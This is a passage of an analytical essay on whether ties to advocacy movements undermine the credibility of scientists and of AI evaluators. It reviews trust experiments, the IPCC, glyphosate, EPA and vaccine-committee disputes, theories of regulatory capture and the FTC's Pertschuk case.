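People may also discount experts for an affiliation they only assume the experts have. *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists* (Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte, 2024) reports experiments with 2,859 participants and a large analysis of Twitter data. The research found that people across the political spectrum hold stereotypes about scientists' politics, such as "scientists are liberal", and that these stereotypes strongly affected how closely people's own politics predicted their trust in scientists.

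*Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* reports that the share of conservative Republicans who thought of scientists as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. But the article finds no solid evidence that scientists distort their research for liberal ends. It cites a study of psychology papers in which findings with a liberal slant replicated just as well as those with a conservative one.

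AI evaluators could easily have the same problem. An evaluator with no connection to effective altruism may still lose credibility if its audience believes that everyone who tests AI models for danger is an effective altruist.

Brief reassurance does little once a whole group distrusts a profession. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025) reports on how much 7,800 Americans trusted scientists in a range of occupations. Conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did, even in fields that contribute to economic growth (AlphaGalileo, *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science*). The researchers also tried several short interventions to raise conservatives' trust, but these had little effect.

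### Scientists who state their values

Some philosophers of science think researchers should state their values so that audiences can allow for them. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how people react to such statements in two online experiments about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that may harm health. Participants saw a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Spence, who said he put public health first, said he put economic growth first, or mentioned no values.

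In the first experiment, with 494 participants, Spence gave his reading of the science. Declaring either value lowered trust in him overall, by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale for public health and 0.89 for economic growth. But the loss depended heavily on whether his conclusion suited his values. Among participants who themselves put public health first, declaring the same priority and concluding that BPA was harmful lowered trust in Spence by 0.92 points, compared with not disclosing his values. When he declared that priority but concluded that BPA was harmless, the loss was 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern was much the same among participants who favoured economic growth when Spence said he did too.

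People discounted even someone on their own side. They seem to have found him less credible because he said what they expected, as participants in Wood's experiment did with the environmental lawyer.

In the second experiment, 482 other participants saw Spence recommend a policy instead. People who put public health first hardly minded when he declared that value and called for stricter regulation (a loss of 0.06). They apparently accepted values in a recommendation but not in a finding. This difference could matter to overseers, who may be asked for both findings and recommendations.

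These results may not be solid. The subgroups were small, sometimes fewer than 100 people, and Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment and compared their results with the original ones. They found no evidence that disclosing values lowers trust, or that sharing the audience's values protects it. The scientist's conclusion did seem to matter. In the original data, too, people trusted Spence 1.33 points more when he said that BPA was harmful than when he said it was safe, a bigger difference than either declaration of values made overall. It is therefore doubtful that scientists lose trust by stating their values. It is also doubtful that they gain any, since neither team found such an effect.

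### Joining the activists

Belonging to a movement goes further than declaring a value. In *The ironic impact of activists*, Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) found that participants associated typical activists with unflattering traits such as militancy and eccentricity. Participants were also less willing to take up environmentally friendly habits when the advice came from a stereotypical activist than when it came from an activist who didn't fit the stereotype.

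In the closest test of how group membership affects scientists' credibility, *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) showed 491 Americans statements from two environmental scientists. One said they belonged to "a couple of environmental activist groups", went to rallies and saw no strong divide between research and activism. The other gave public talks and interviews "as a neutral expert".

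Participants judged the activist 0.15 standard deviations less competent and slightly more hypocritical. They thought the two were equally moral and friendly, and agreed with them about equally. This is a very small penalty for such a blunt admission. The activist admitted to membership, rallies, lobbying and political passion all at once, so membership alone may have had a smaller effect.

In a second experiment, with 636 participants, the activist had just been arrested for trying to block a train, while the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures. The activist lost much more than in the first experiment, with perceived expertise falling by 0.63 standard deviations and the credibility of the findings by 0.54. Trust in other scientists working on the same subject fell by 0.25 standard deviations.

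Even activists found the arrested scientist's findings less credible. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants who described themselves as activists rated the credibility of those findings at 8.1, compared with 8.9 for the scientist who stuck to teaching. Other participants gave 6.0 and 7.8, so the drop was roughly half as large among the more sympathetic audience.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 2,856 Americans read a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and in others no scientist appeared. The scientist's involvement didn't lower trust in environmental scientists generally. The data were 38 times more probable if involvement had no effect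 on that trust than if it had an effect.

The evidence about the individual scientist was far weaker, with a ratio of less than two. Participants could rate him only in the versions where he appeared, so the researchers could compare a scientist who endorsed a protest with one who joined it, but not with one who did neither. Both papers could therefore be right about him, but they disagree about whether the damage spreads to his colleagues. The set-up may explain the difference. Participants in the experiments by Thürmer and colleagues read about an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which makes the contrast hard to miss, while those in the other study read a single news story and had nobody to compare the protester with.

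An older study helps explain why the mild activist seemed less competent but still of good character. Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) used survey data to study what makes people trust sources of information about environmental risks. Trust depended on whether a source seemed knowledgeable, open and honest, and concerned about others, as Beall and colleagues also note. Each kind of source gained the most trust by defying the negative stereotype people already had of it: companies by seeming to care, government by seeming committed, and citizen groups by seeming knowledgeable.

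An overseer from a movement is in roughly the position of a citizen group. Its audience probably believes that it cares about safety but suspects that this concern distorts its judgment. If so, further assurances of good intentions will do little to build trust, and visible technical skill should do more. The 1997 study was a survey, so it shows which impressions were associated with trust but can't prove that changing those impressions would change trust.

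### Why some scientists got away with it

The results look less contradictory on a common scale. The table converts the figures from Beall and colleagues into standard deviations and puts them beside those from Zhang and from Thürmer and colleagues.

| What the source did | Who judged | Change in credibility (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist proposed a controversial law on severe weather | US adults | +0.18 |
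| Scientist declared membership of activist groups | US adults | −0.15 (competence) |
| Scientist proposed compulsory flu shots | US adults | −0.27 |
| Scientist was arrested at a blockade | US adults | −0.63 (expertise) |
| Journal endorsed Biden | Biden supporters | +0.11 (being well informed) |
| Journal endorsed Biden | Trump supporters | −0.85 (being well informed) |

Most of these figures are averages over all respondents, which can hide large differences between groups. If Zhang had pooled Trump and Biden supporters, the endorsement would have appeared to lower *Nature*'s rating by only about 0.27 standard deviations, the same as the flu shots lowered Dr Wilson's. A reader would have missed that about two-fifths of the sample had lost much of their trust in the journal. An overseer whose average rating holds up may have a similar problem if the people who stopped trusting it include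 those who decide whether to act on its findings.

But hostile audiences don't always react more strongly. In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives found Dr Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Dablander and colleagues likewise found that a scientist's protest affected Republicans and Democrats about equally, if at all. These audiences may already have assumed that a climate scientist was on the other side, and so learned nothing new from the advocacy. Many Trump supporters did learn something new from *Nature*'s endorsement, which was of their opponent.

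A source's credibility also depends on what the source asks for. "Do something about climate change" offends few people, whereas a particular policy creates identifiable losers, and endorsing a candidate antagonizes everyone who supports the other one. Zhang uses a scale from the climate scientist Simon Donner, who argued that scientists risk more credibility as their statements rely more on value judgments and their own view of the world. Backing a candidate is near the top of that scale, and Kotcher's policy statements are lower down. The findings fit the scale well but not perfectly, because one of Wilson's climate proposals was higher on it than a general call for action, yet neither reduced his credibility.

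It is less clear whether institutions lose more credibility than individuals. *Nature* lost far more than Dr Wilson did, but its action was also far more partisan, and none of these experiments had a person and an institution do the same thing. There are reasons to suspect a difference. People often have more confidence in particular scientists than in the agencies that employ them, as *There is not one public* notes of environmental management. An institution's statement also commits all its staff, including those who disagree. If so, an evaluator's staff could hold strong private opinions with less loss of credibility than if the organisation adopted them, but there is little evidence for this.

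### What people say they want

When asked in general terms, most people support scientists getting involved in policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries a majority trust scientists and want them to take a larger part in society and policymaking. Worldwide, 54% favoured advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

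Americans are more divided over whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% said they should, including 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans. In another survey, four in ten Americans preferred that scientists concentrate on establishing the facts. A scientist who relies on the majority's approval could therefore still lose the support of most Republicans.

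In a 2021 study that van Sebille and colleagues summarise, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said that climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. But people saw a hypothetical scientist who did so as less objective, though no less honest or trustworthy. Most scientists can accept that loss, but an overseer may not be able to, because much of an overseer's value lies in being objective.

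### From scientists to overseers

*Public perception of scientists* describes the experiment that comes closest to oversight. Americans chose between imaginary scientists for a public advisory role, and the researchers varied each candidate's field, employer, sex, race and party. Overall, people preferred someone politically neutral, but Republicans were keen on fellow Republicans, and Democrats liked fellow Democrats almost as much as they liked independents. A partisan tie therefore counted against a candidate mainly when it was to the other party. Candidates from universities did better than those from industry or government, which should worry AI companies that hope to be trusted to check themselves.

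Choosing an adviser is still different from accepting a verdict. Nearly all the other experiments tested how ordinary people, usually in the United States, react to one statement by one scientist, usually about the environment. None tested senators or company executives. Participants learned about the scientist's commitments from a neutral researcher or from the scientist, and answered within minutes. A real overseer's opponents can bring up its ties for months and describe them in hostile terms. That could do much more damage than in the experiments, or people could lose interest in the accusation. We can't tell which from one-off surveys.

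Most experiments tested something the scientist did, such as writing an article or getting arrested, whereas critics usually object to AI evaluators' grants, former jobs and friendships. People may judge those ties more leniently than a rally or more harshly than an open declaration. The activist in the first experiment by Thürmer and colleagues announced the connection, and participants in these studies never discovered a tie for themselves, for example in a funding database.

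Almost nobody has tested whether taking sides reduces the credibility of people who can stop a product. Dr Wilson could recommend compulsory flu shots but couldn't order anyone to have one, so participants who disagreed with him could ignore him. A company and its investors can't ignore an overseer who has just blocked a launch.

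## What happened when scientific advisers had ties to advocacy groups?

Disputes over scientific advisers can last for years, and some of those advisers help decide what a company may sell or what an insurer must pay for. Four examples since 2011 involved the UN's climate panel, a cancer review of a weedkiller, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the committee that recommends vaccines to Americans.

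### Conflicts of interest and points of view

The US National Academies, which assemble expert panels to advise the government, distinguish a conflict of interest from a strong point of view. Their 2003 policy defines a conflict as a financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage, and a person with a conflict normally can't serve. A point of view is a position held for intellectual reasons or through close association with a group. The Academies usually balance it by appointing people with other views, though they may exclude a person who seems unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

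Other bodies have copied the distinction. Outside reviewers advised the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, to consider adopting it, according to a background paper the IPCC posted (2018). Under the IPCC's current policy (2024), a person who sincerely holds a view and doesn't stand to gain from it has no conflict of interest. Authors must still disclose significant and relevant ties, which may include a seat on an advocacy group's board. The IAP, a network of science academies, says a panel may need a member with a strong view to balance another member's.

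Financial conflicts and firm opinions need different remedies because a scientist can sell shares but can't drop a conviction on request. A panel that excluded everyone with firm opinions would also lose many of the people who know the subject best. It can include people with opposing views instead, but that only works if whoever picks the panel wants balance and can find qualified people on more than one side.

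In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also requires the membership of government advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The Act doesn't specify which points of view count. A vaccine committee could reflect the range of views among scientists who study vaccines and still look badly unbalanced to a parent who distrusts vaccines. In 1989, three appeals judges in Washington disagreed about whether "fairly balanced" was definite enough for a court to apply.

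### A Greenpeace employee on the climate panel

On 9 May 2011 the IPCC announced that renewable sources could provide close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. It released the full report five weeks later. Stephen McIntyre, a persistent critic of the panel, then traced the figure to a scenario developed by Sven Teske, a Greenpeace employee who was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed the scenario. In *IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (2011), posted on Climate Audit, McIntyre added that the IPCC's chairman had written a preface for Greenpeace's version of the study, and he wanted everyone in the working group responsible for the report dismissed.

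Less hostile observers were also unhappy. The environmental writer Mark Lynas told The Scientist in an interview (*Debate over climate panel*, 2011) that the appearance of a conflict mattered even if nobody could prove one. The Economist's *The IPCC and Greenpeace* (2011) rejected the idea that the panel was a sounding board for green activists, but still found serious problems.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, replied in a scientific journal with *Different views ensure IPCC balance*. He pointed out that the German Aerospace Center had carried out the study and a peer-reviewed journal had published it. It was one of 164 scenarios, and the whole chapter team had chosen it for closer analysis. He also cited a US National Academy of Sciences rule that experts may generally review their own work when it is only part of a wider body of material. The rule easily covers one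 scenario in 164, but it fits this case less well because the team examined only four scenarios in depth and the press office put Teske's in the first line of its announcement.

Teske's influence was probably small. He was one of nine lead authors of the chapter, and another came from the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011), there was no evidence that he or Greenpeace had influenced the press release or the summary for policymakers. Skeptical Science's *McManufactured Controversy* counted three contributors to the report from the oil company Chevron, and noted that McIntyre and his allies hadn't complained about contributors from the oil industry.

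Nobody showed that the report itself was wrong. It didn't predict that renewables would supply 77% of energy in 2050. That figure came from an optimistic scenario, and the lowest of the four scenarios put the share at only 15%. The press release did mislead people, though, because it didn't mention that the optimistic scenario assumed falling energy use. In that scenario, renewables supply 314 of 407 exajoules, or 77%. The same 314 exajoules would be only 42% of the 749 supplied in the lowest scenario.

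Greenpeace's forecasts were also more accurate than its critics might have expected. CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015) compared several forecasts with later results. Greenpeace's 2010 scenario matched the growth of wind power almost exactly and underestimated solar, while the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts were far too low. Five years of data on two technologies can't show that a scenario for 2050 is right, but they are evidence against assuming that a campaign group's numbers must be inflated.

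The IPCC kept the report and kept Teske as an author. According to the IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, the IPCC had approved a conflict-of-interest policy that May, after an outside review recommended one, and in November it adopted a disclosure form and procedures for applying the policy. In July, Pielke (2011) had complained in *Why IPCC Has Lost Trust* that the policy wouldn't take effect until the next major assessment was finished. Even if the policy had been in force, it might not have kept Teske out, since under it, author teams are expected to include people with different affiliations. Teske could have answered most of the criticism by staying on the chapter but leaving the room when his colleagues discussed his scenario.

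### An environmental group's scientist and the glyphosate review

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. One of the experts at the meeting was Christopher Portier, an American scientist who also worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. ACSH's *Chris Portier Denies Being Paid By EDF Is A Conflict Of Interest* quotes his later testimony that he spent one day a week there, working on air pollution and climate change. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying and defended him, put it at two days.

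IARC knew about the job and treated it as a real or apparent conflict of interest, so it made Portier an "Invited Specialist", a category for experts whose knowledge the agency wants despite such conflicts. According to slides from OEHHA, California's office for environmental health hazards, including experts with conflicts can erode confidence in a review, but leaving out prominent experts can make its science look weaker. IARC's director wrote to Congress that Invited Specialists don't chair meetings, draft text on cancer data or take part in evaluations (Wild, 2017). In a later letter, he confirmed that Portier could read all the drafts and speak in discussions, and that IARC had published his declared conflict on its website (Wild, 2018).

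Critics still said, falsely, that IARC had hidden Portier's tie to the Environmental Defense Fund. *Will World Health Organization force review of IARC's glyphosate cancer determination?* (2016), an article on the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project, called Portier an environmental activist and a key person behind the decision, and claimed that insiders had "quietly inserted him".

Portier's tie to a law firm was more awkward. Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, wrote that Portier had become a litigation consultant within nine days of IARC's announcement. Smith's letter, which Domel quotes in a Texas Farm Bureau article, added that Portier had already been working with the same law firm for months when he joined the review. Smith based this on Portier's testimony in a lawsuit. IARC answered that Portier had no contract with litigation lawyers relating to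 glyphosate in April 2014, when he chaired the group that advised it on which substances to review. That is a fair defence of the 2014 group, but paid work for a law firm is a financial interest, and readers who learned of it two years after the review had reason to wonder whether there was more that IARC didn't know.

The classification is still disputed. Portier (2016), a commentary defending the review, acknowledged that the evidence from people was limited. Studies that compared cancer patients with healthy people linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The one study that had followed a large group of users over time found no clear link. It estimated the risk at 1.1 times normal, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 1.9 times. IARC also relied on animal and laboratory evidence. Later in 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause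 cancer, and the EPA reached a similar view.

IARC and the regulators disagree partly because they ask different questions. IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while regulators mostly consider the levels people actually encounter. They also used different evidence, since regulators considered unpublished company studies that IARC did not. The regulators' case has also had setbacks. In 2022 a US appeals court threw out the EPA's conclusion about cancer as poorly supported, and in 2025 a journal retracted an influential review that had found glyphosate safe, over evidence that employees of Monsanto, glyphosate's maker, had secretly helped write it.

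IARC kept its classification and defended its process. Testimony published by the House Science Committee Democrats compared the attacks on the agency to the tobacco industry's old tactic of questioning scientists' integrity and conflicts of interest. In a May 2026 monograph for the Washington Legal Foundation, Schachtman was still using glyphosate as an example of what he considers wrong with IARC's conflict rules.

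Portier's job is unlikely to have decided the outcome. The 17 members of the working group made the evaluation, and he wasn't one of them. He might have persuaded some of them in discussion, but a critic who thinks he misled them needs to say which of his arguments was wrong, and the dispute is then about that argument rather than his job.

### Barring grant holders from the EPA's panels

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the EPA's administrator, issued a directive that barred anyone holding an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years, and argued that people who depend on the agency's money can't advise it independently.

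The argument has some merit, since a scientist who hopes to renew a grant has some reason to stay on good terms with the funder. Critics of METR make a similar point about philanthropic money. But Pruitt's rule was lopsided. It exempted state, tribal and local agencies that held grants, and it still allowed scientists paid by the companies the EPA regulates to serve. The rule affected universities most, because the EPA gives research grants to many of the leading university scientists in the field.

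Pruitt didn't identify any advice that the grants had corrupted, so there was no finding to disprove. In terms of the earlier probability examples, he proposed throwing out a group's testimony without estimating how biased it was.

Three courts ruled against the EPA in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York held that the agency hadn't given a good reason for ending its long practice of letting grant holders serve as advisers, and later struck down the part of the directive that barred them. In March the First Circuit appeals court in Boston revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed, holding that judges can enforce the requirement of fair balance. In April the federal appeals court in Washington found the directive unlawful because the EPA had departed from its earlier position on grants without explaining why.

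None of the judges ruled out the possibility that grants could bias an adviser, and an agency with evidence and a reasoned explanation might still be able to impose such a rule. The EPA abandoned its rule, but the dispute over its panels continued. In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator dismissed all the members of two of the most important committees, saying that this would restore the committees' integrity. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the members of the same two committees.

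### Replacing the whole vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but its power is more than advisory. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) explained that federal law requires insurers to cover, at no cost to patients, the vaccines the committee recommends, and that the committee sets the list of vaccines the government buys for children in a public programme.

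In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. Kennedy, who had spent years campaigning against vaccines, said that conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp. His department also noted that the Biden administration had appointed every member and that, without the removals, President Trump couldn't have chosen a majority until 2028.

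The charge about conflicts of interest was out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy's better argument was about points of view. Many Americans have doubts about the vaccine schedule, and nobody on the old committee strongly shared them. If balance means reflecting the public's range of opinion, he had a case for adding a sceptic or two.

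He went much further. One of his first appointees, the nurse Vicky Pebsworth, had long worked with the National Vaccine Information Center, an advocacy group that questions the safety of vaccines. Another, the physician Robert Malone, was well known for attacking COVID-19 vaccines. Malone and a third appointee, the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, had also worked as paid experts in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, a financial tie like Portier's. Arizona's public health association, AzPHA, complained that many of the new members were influencers with "strident anti-vaccine opinions".

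The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups sued over the appointments and three of the new committee's votes, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). One vote was against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. The other two replaced routine recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and the newborn hepatitis B dose with a decision between patient and doctor. The groups also challenged a January 2026 memo in which the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, mostly without consulting even the new committee.

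These votes put the committee at odds with most expert bodies. The World Health Organization recommends a hepatitis B dose within a day of birth. The committee's defenders could point to Denmark, which doesn't vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B. The January memo also followed an instruction from the president to learn from peer countries. But countries that skip the dose generally rely on finding infected mothers during pregnancy, and the patchier US health system makes that harder.

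On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the votes, the memo and the appointments of 13 of the 15 new members. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the balance rule, but mainly because of the members' lack of expertise. According to the educational site History of Vaccines, he thought only about six of the 15 had meaningful experience. RedState's *Judge Blocks RFK Vaccine Overhaul and Freezes Newly Rebuilt Advisory Committee* (2026) quotes him as writing that a committee of non-experts can't embody balanced views "within the relevant scientific community". He therefore measured balance among scientists, and didn't have to decide whether a qualified vaccine sceptic could serve.

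Malone called Murphy a "rogue judge" who should be impeached, according to CIDRAP's *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court*. The government made a more serious argument in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), where its lawyers wrote that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". It appealed only the block on the appointments.

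The First Circuit heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy hadn't explained in his order why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Kennedy could therefore get the block lifted even if his appointments were unlawful. By then the committee hadn't met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

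Many doctors and states had stopped waiting for the committee's advice by then. The AAP published its own childhood schedule, which kept vaccines that the CDC had downgraded. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint guidance, and several north-eastern states set up a similar group. Polls by KFF, a health research organisation, found that 63% of Americans trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information in September 2023, 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. The new committee doesn't account for the whole decline, because trust was already falling and Kennedy changed much else at the CDC. But the polls show no sign that replacing the members restored public confidence, as he had promised it would.

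### Can a conviction be a conflict of interest?

Kennedy removed people for alleged financial conflicts and appointed several others whose main ties were to a cause. A rule covering only financial conflicts would have given little reason to object to most of these appointees. This is one reason some ethicists want to treat strong convictions as conflicts of interest too.

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy (2016) argue against this in *Why Having a (Non-Financial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. They point to extensive evidence that commercial money biases research at every stage, and much less evidence that beliefs or personal history do. Everyone has both, so if these count as conflicts of interest, everyone is conflicted and the term no longer helps decide who should step aside. They also worry that rules against such interests would exclude people for who they are and distract attention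 from money. To counter slanted beliefs, they recommend a varied group of people using sound methods.

Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth (2018) disagree in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. They see no meaningful difference in principle between financial and non-financial interests, since either can lead a person to judge in ways that conflict with their duty, and the two are often hard to separate. A scientist who has defended a theory for 30 years may want it to be true more than a colleague with a few hundred dollars of drug company stock wants the company's drug to sell. There may also be little evidence about convictions only because few researchers have looked for it.

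Bero and Grundy seem right about beliefs on their own. If believing that glyphosate is dangerous disqualified someone from reviewing it, believing that it is safe would have to do the same, and only people who had never thought about the matter could review it. The critics have a stronger case when an adviser's job depends on a belief, because the adviser then has more to lose by reaching the opposite conclusion. A scientist who privately favours wind power would lose a little pride by deciding that it can't meet demand, but a renewable energy director at Greenpeace who announced the same conclusion might lose their job.

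By this standard, a salary from an advocacy group is close to an ordinary financial conflict, agreement with the group is only a point of view, and grants and friendships fall somewhere between. One weakness of the test is that a person who changes their mind can lose their whole social circle without losing any money, and no disclosure form measures that. A panel can partly compensate by including people from outside the circle.

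### Which ties did the most damage?

IARC was stricter than the IPCC about a weaker tie. It kept a part-time adviser to an environmental group away from the evaluation, while the IPCC let a Greenpeace employee help assess his own scenario. Yet the dispute over glyphosate lasted far longer. The money at stake probably explains much of this, since IARC's finding helped set off thousands of lawsuits against Monsanto, and no company faced anything similar over a scenario for 2050. An overseer can therefore handle a tie correctly and still face years of attacks over it. IARC's rules did give it a good answer to the attacks, which has some value with undecided people.

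The number of affiliated people matters a great deal. Eight other lead authors could overrule Teske, and Portier had no vote. That check is missing when most of a panel shares an outlook, as with the evaluators who shared assumptions in the earlier example. Critics of the old vaccine committee said it also had this problem. Its members shared a favourable view of vaccines, but they had reached it in a field with extensive published evidence, and foreign panels that Kennedy's critics had no part in choosing mostly agreed with them.

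Disclosure helped, but only with the connections it covered. The IPCC published its authors' affiliations with the summary in May 2011, and Greenpeace's *New IPCC report reveals* (2011) named Teske as a lead author the same day. In June, McIntyre discovered that the headline number was Teske's. IARC had disclosed Portier's job at the Environmental Defense Fund, but his work for a law firm came out in his sworn testimony. In both disputes, the critics' best material was a connection the institution hadn't pointed out. A list of affiliations is therefore less useful than a statement of which findings each affiliation relates to.

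An unusual conclusion also attracts scrutiny of the people behind it. Critics went through Portier's contracts after IARC disagreed with other agencies, and Congress probably wouldn't have written letters about him if IARC had found glyphosate harmless. Some of this scrutiny is sensible, because a conclusion no other agency shares is more likely to be wrong. But agreement between agencies can also mislead when they all read the same company studies, and IARC can't be blamed for disagreeing with evidence it had no chance to examine in public.

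All four cases became famous because somebody objected. Thousands of scientists with ties to advocacy groups have presumably sat on advisory panels without anyone minding, but nobody has a good count. These disputes can show how people use a tie against an adviser but not how often it happens, and an overseer who judged the danger from famous cases alone would probably overestimate it.

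## Can a regulator be captured by a movement?

Kennedy's opponents could say that a movement had taken over the vaccine committee, and critics of AI safety bodies say much the same about effective altruism. This is usually called capture, which means steering an overseer away from the public interest and towards the interest or outlook of a particular group. Scholars developed the idea mainly to explain how industries come to control their regulators. It isn't obvious that it also fits people who want more regulation and make no money from it.

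### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He began with favours that an industry can't easily secure without government, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. These are worth a great deal to a handful of firms, so each has good reason to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. The cost is spread across millions of customers, who each lose a few dollars and mostly never notice. Politicians need money and votes, the industry supplies them, and the agency ends up protecting the companies it is meant to restrain. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since it was created in 1938.

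This doesn't describe an advocacy movement very well. Parents who want fewer cereal adverts on television are on the losing side of Stigler's arithmetic, because each of them has only a little to gain. A movement can overcome that if it has rich donors or very committed volunteers, but then conviction is doing the work that profit does in his account. (Whether AI safety rules are profitable for AI companies is a separate dispute.)

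In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak described how regulators can be captured without financial incentives. He wanted to explain why American regulators had been so lenient with banks before the 2008 crash, even though many of them believed they were serving the public. When the evidence doesn't settle whether a complicated financial product is dangerous, officials have to decide whose arguments to trust, and social cues influence that choice. They lean towards people they see as their own kind (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know and will meet again (relationships). An official who admired bankers and spent a lot of time with them could come to see deregulation as common sense.

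A movement can capture a regulator by all three routes. A regulator can identify with consumer advocates, admire them and socialize with them just as easily, and AI is at least as confusing as mortgage derivatives. The mechanism might even work better for a movement, because an official who notices that they always agree with people trying to protect children will probably feel less uneasy than one who notices that they always agree with the banks.

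An official who leans towards a movement will usually hear from the industry anyway, because companies send lawyers to hearings and complain about draft rules. Bank customers, by contrast, seldom turned up to argue with the banks. The industry's objections are a weaker check when one movement pays for most of the research in a field and trains most of its experts.

Cultural capture is also easy to allege. Everyone has friends and people they admire, so an accuser can find ties of identity, status and relationship in any official's life.

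### What would count as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book containing Kwak's essay, thought people made accusations of capture too freely. They define capture as a regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

Their standard of proof follows from the definition. The accuser has to say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could disprove. The accuser then has to show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry pursued this change effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

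Read literally, this means that a movement can't capture a regulator, since it isn't the regulated industry. Rather than settle the question by definition, it is fairer to replace "industry" with "movement" and keep the same standard. Harm to the public interest then becomes the hardest part to prove. A bank's profits are easy to distinguish from the public's welfare, but a movement's goal is whatever its members believe the public's welfare to be. Critics therefore need an independent argument that a rule was bad for everyone else, not just evidence that it pleased the movement. They also need more than a list of the regulator's friends and former jobs, which shows only that capture was possible.

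### The chairman from the consumer movement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. In 1977 President Carter made Michael Pertschuk its chairman. Pertschuk had worked for the Senate Commerce Committee for 14 years and was close to the consumer movement, whose best-known figure was the campaigner Ralph Nader. The law professor Ernest Gellhorn called Carter's election and Pertschuk's appointment the movement's "capstone".

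Three advocacy groups petitioned the FTC to restrict television advertising to children, according to *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004). In November 1977 Pertschuk spoke at a conference run by one of them, Action for Children's Television. He complained of the "moral myopia of children's television advertising" and said advertisers exploited children's trust. The next day he sent the speech to an acquaintance, explaining he had tried to lay the groundwork for "a fundamental assault" on television advertising to young children.

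A letter he wrote the following week to the head of the Food and Drug Administration looks worse. In it he called children's advertising "inherently unfair". He added that the FTC wouldn't have to prove that sugared cereals damaged health, only that there was a substantial controversy over whether they did, which was "a much lower burden of proof".

In April 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand what an advert is for. For older children, it would ban adverts for the sugary foods that were worst for their teeth, and make companies that advertised other sugary foods pay for health messages. Eleven days later, advertisers and toy makers asked Pertschuk to withdraw, saying he had prejudged the matter. He refused, and his fellow commissioners backed him. The companies sued, Kellogg joined them, and in November 1978 Judge Gerhard Gesell barred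 him from the proceeding.

### Two tests for a closed mind

Gesell relied on a test that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had set in 1970 in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC had accused a charm school of false advertising, including a claim that its courses qualified students to be airline stewardesses. A hearing judge dismissed the charges, and the FTC's lawyers appealed to the commissioners. While the appeal was pending, FTC chairman Paul Rand Dixon gave a speech to newspaper people mocking adverts about becoming an air hostess "by attending a charm school". Six months later he took part in the decision against the school.

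The appeals court threw out that decision. Under the *Cinderella* test, an official can't judge a particular party if a disinterested observer might conclude that the official has "in some measure" decided the facts and the law in advance. The school didn't have to prove that Dixon was actually biased.

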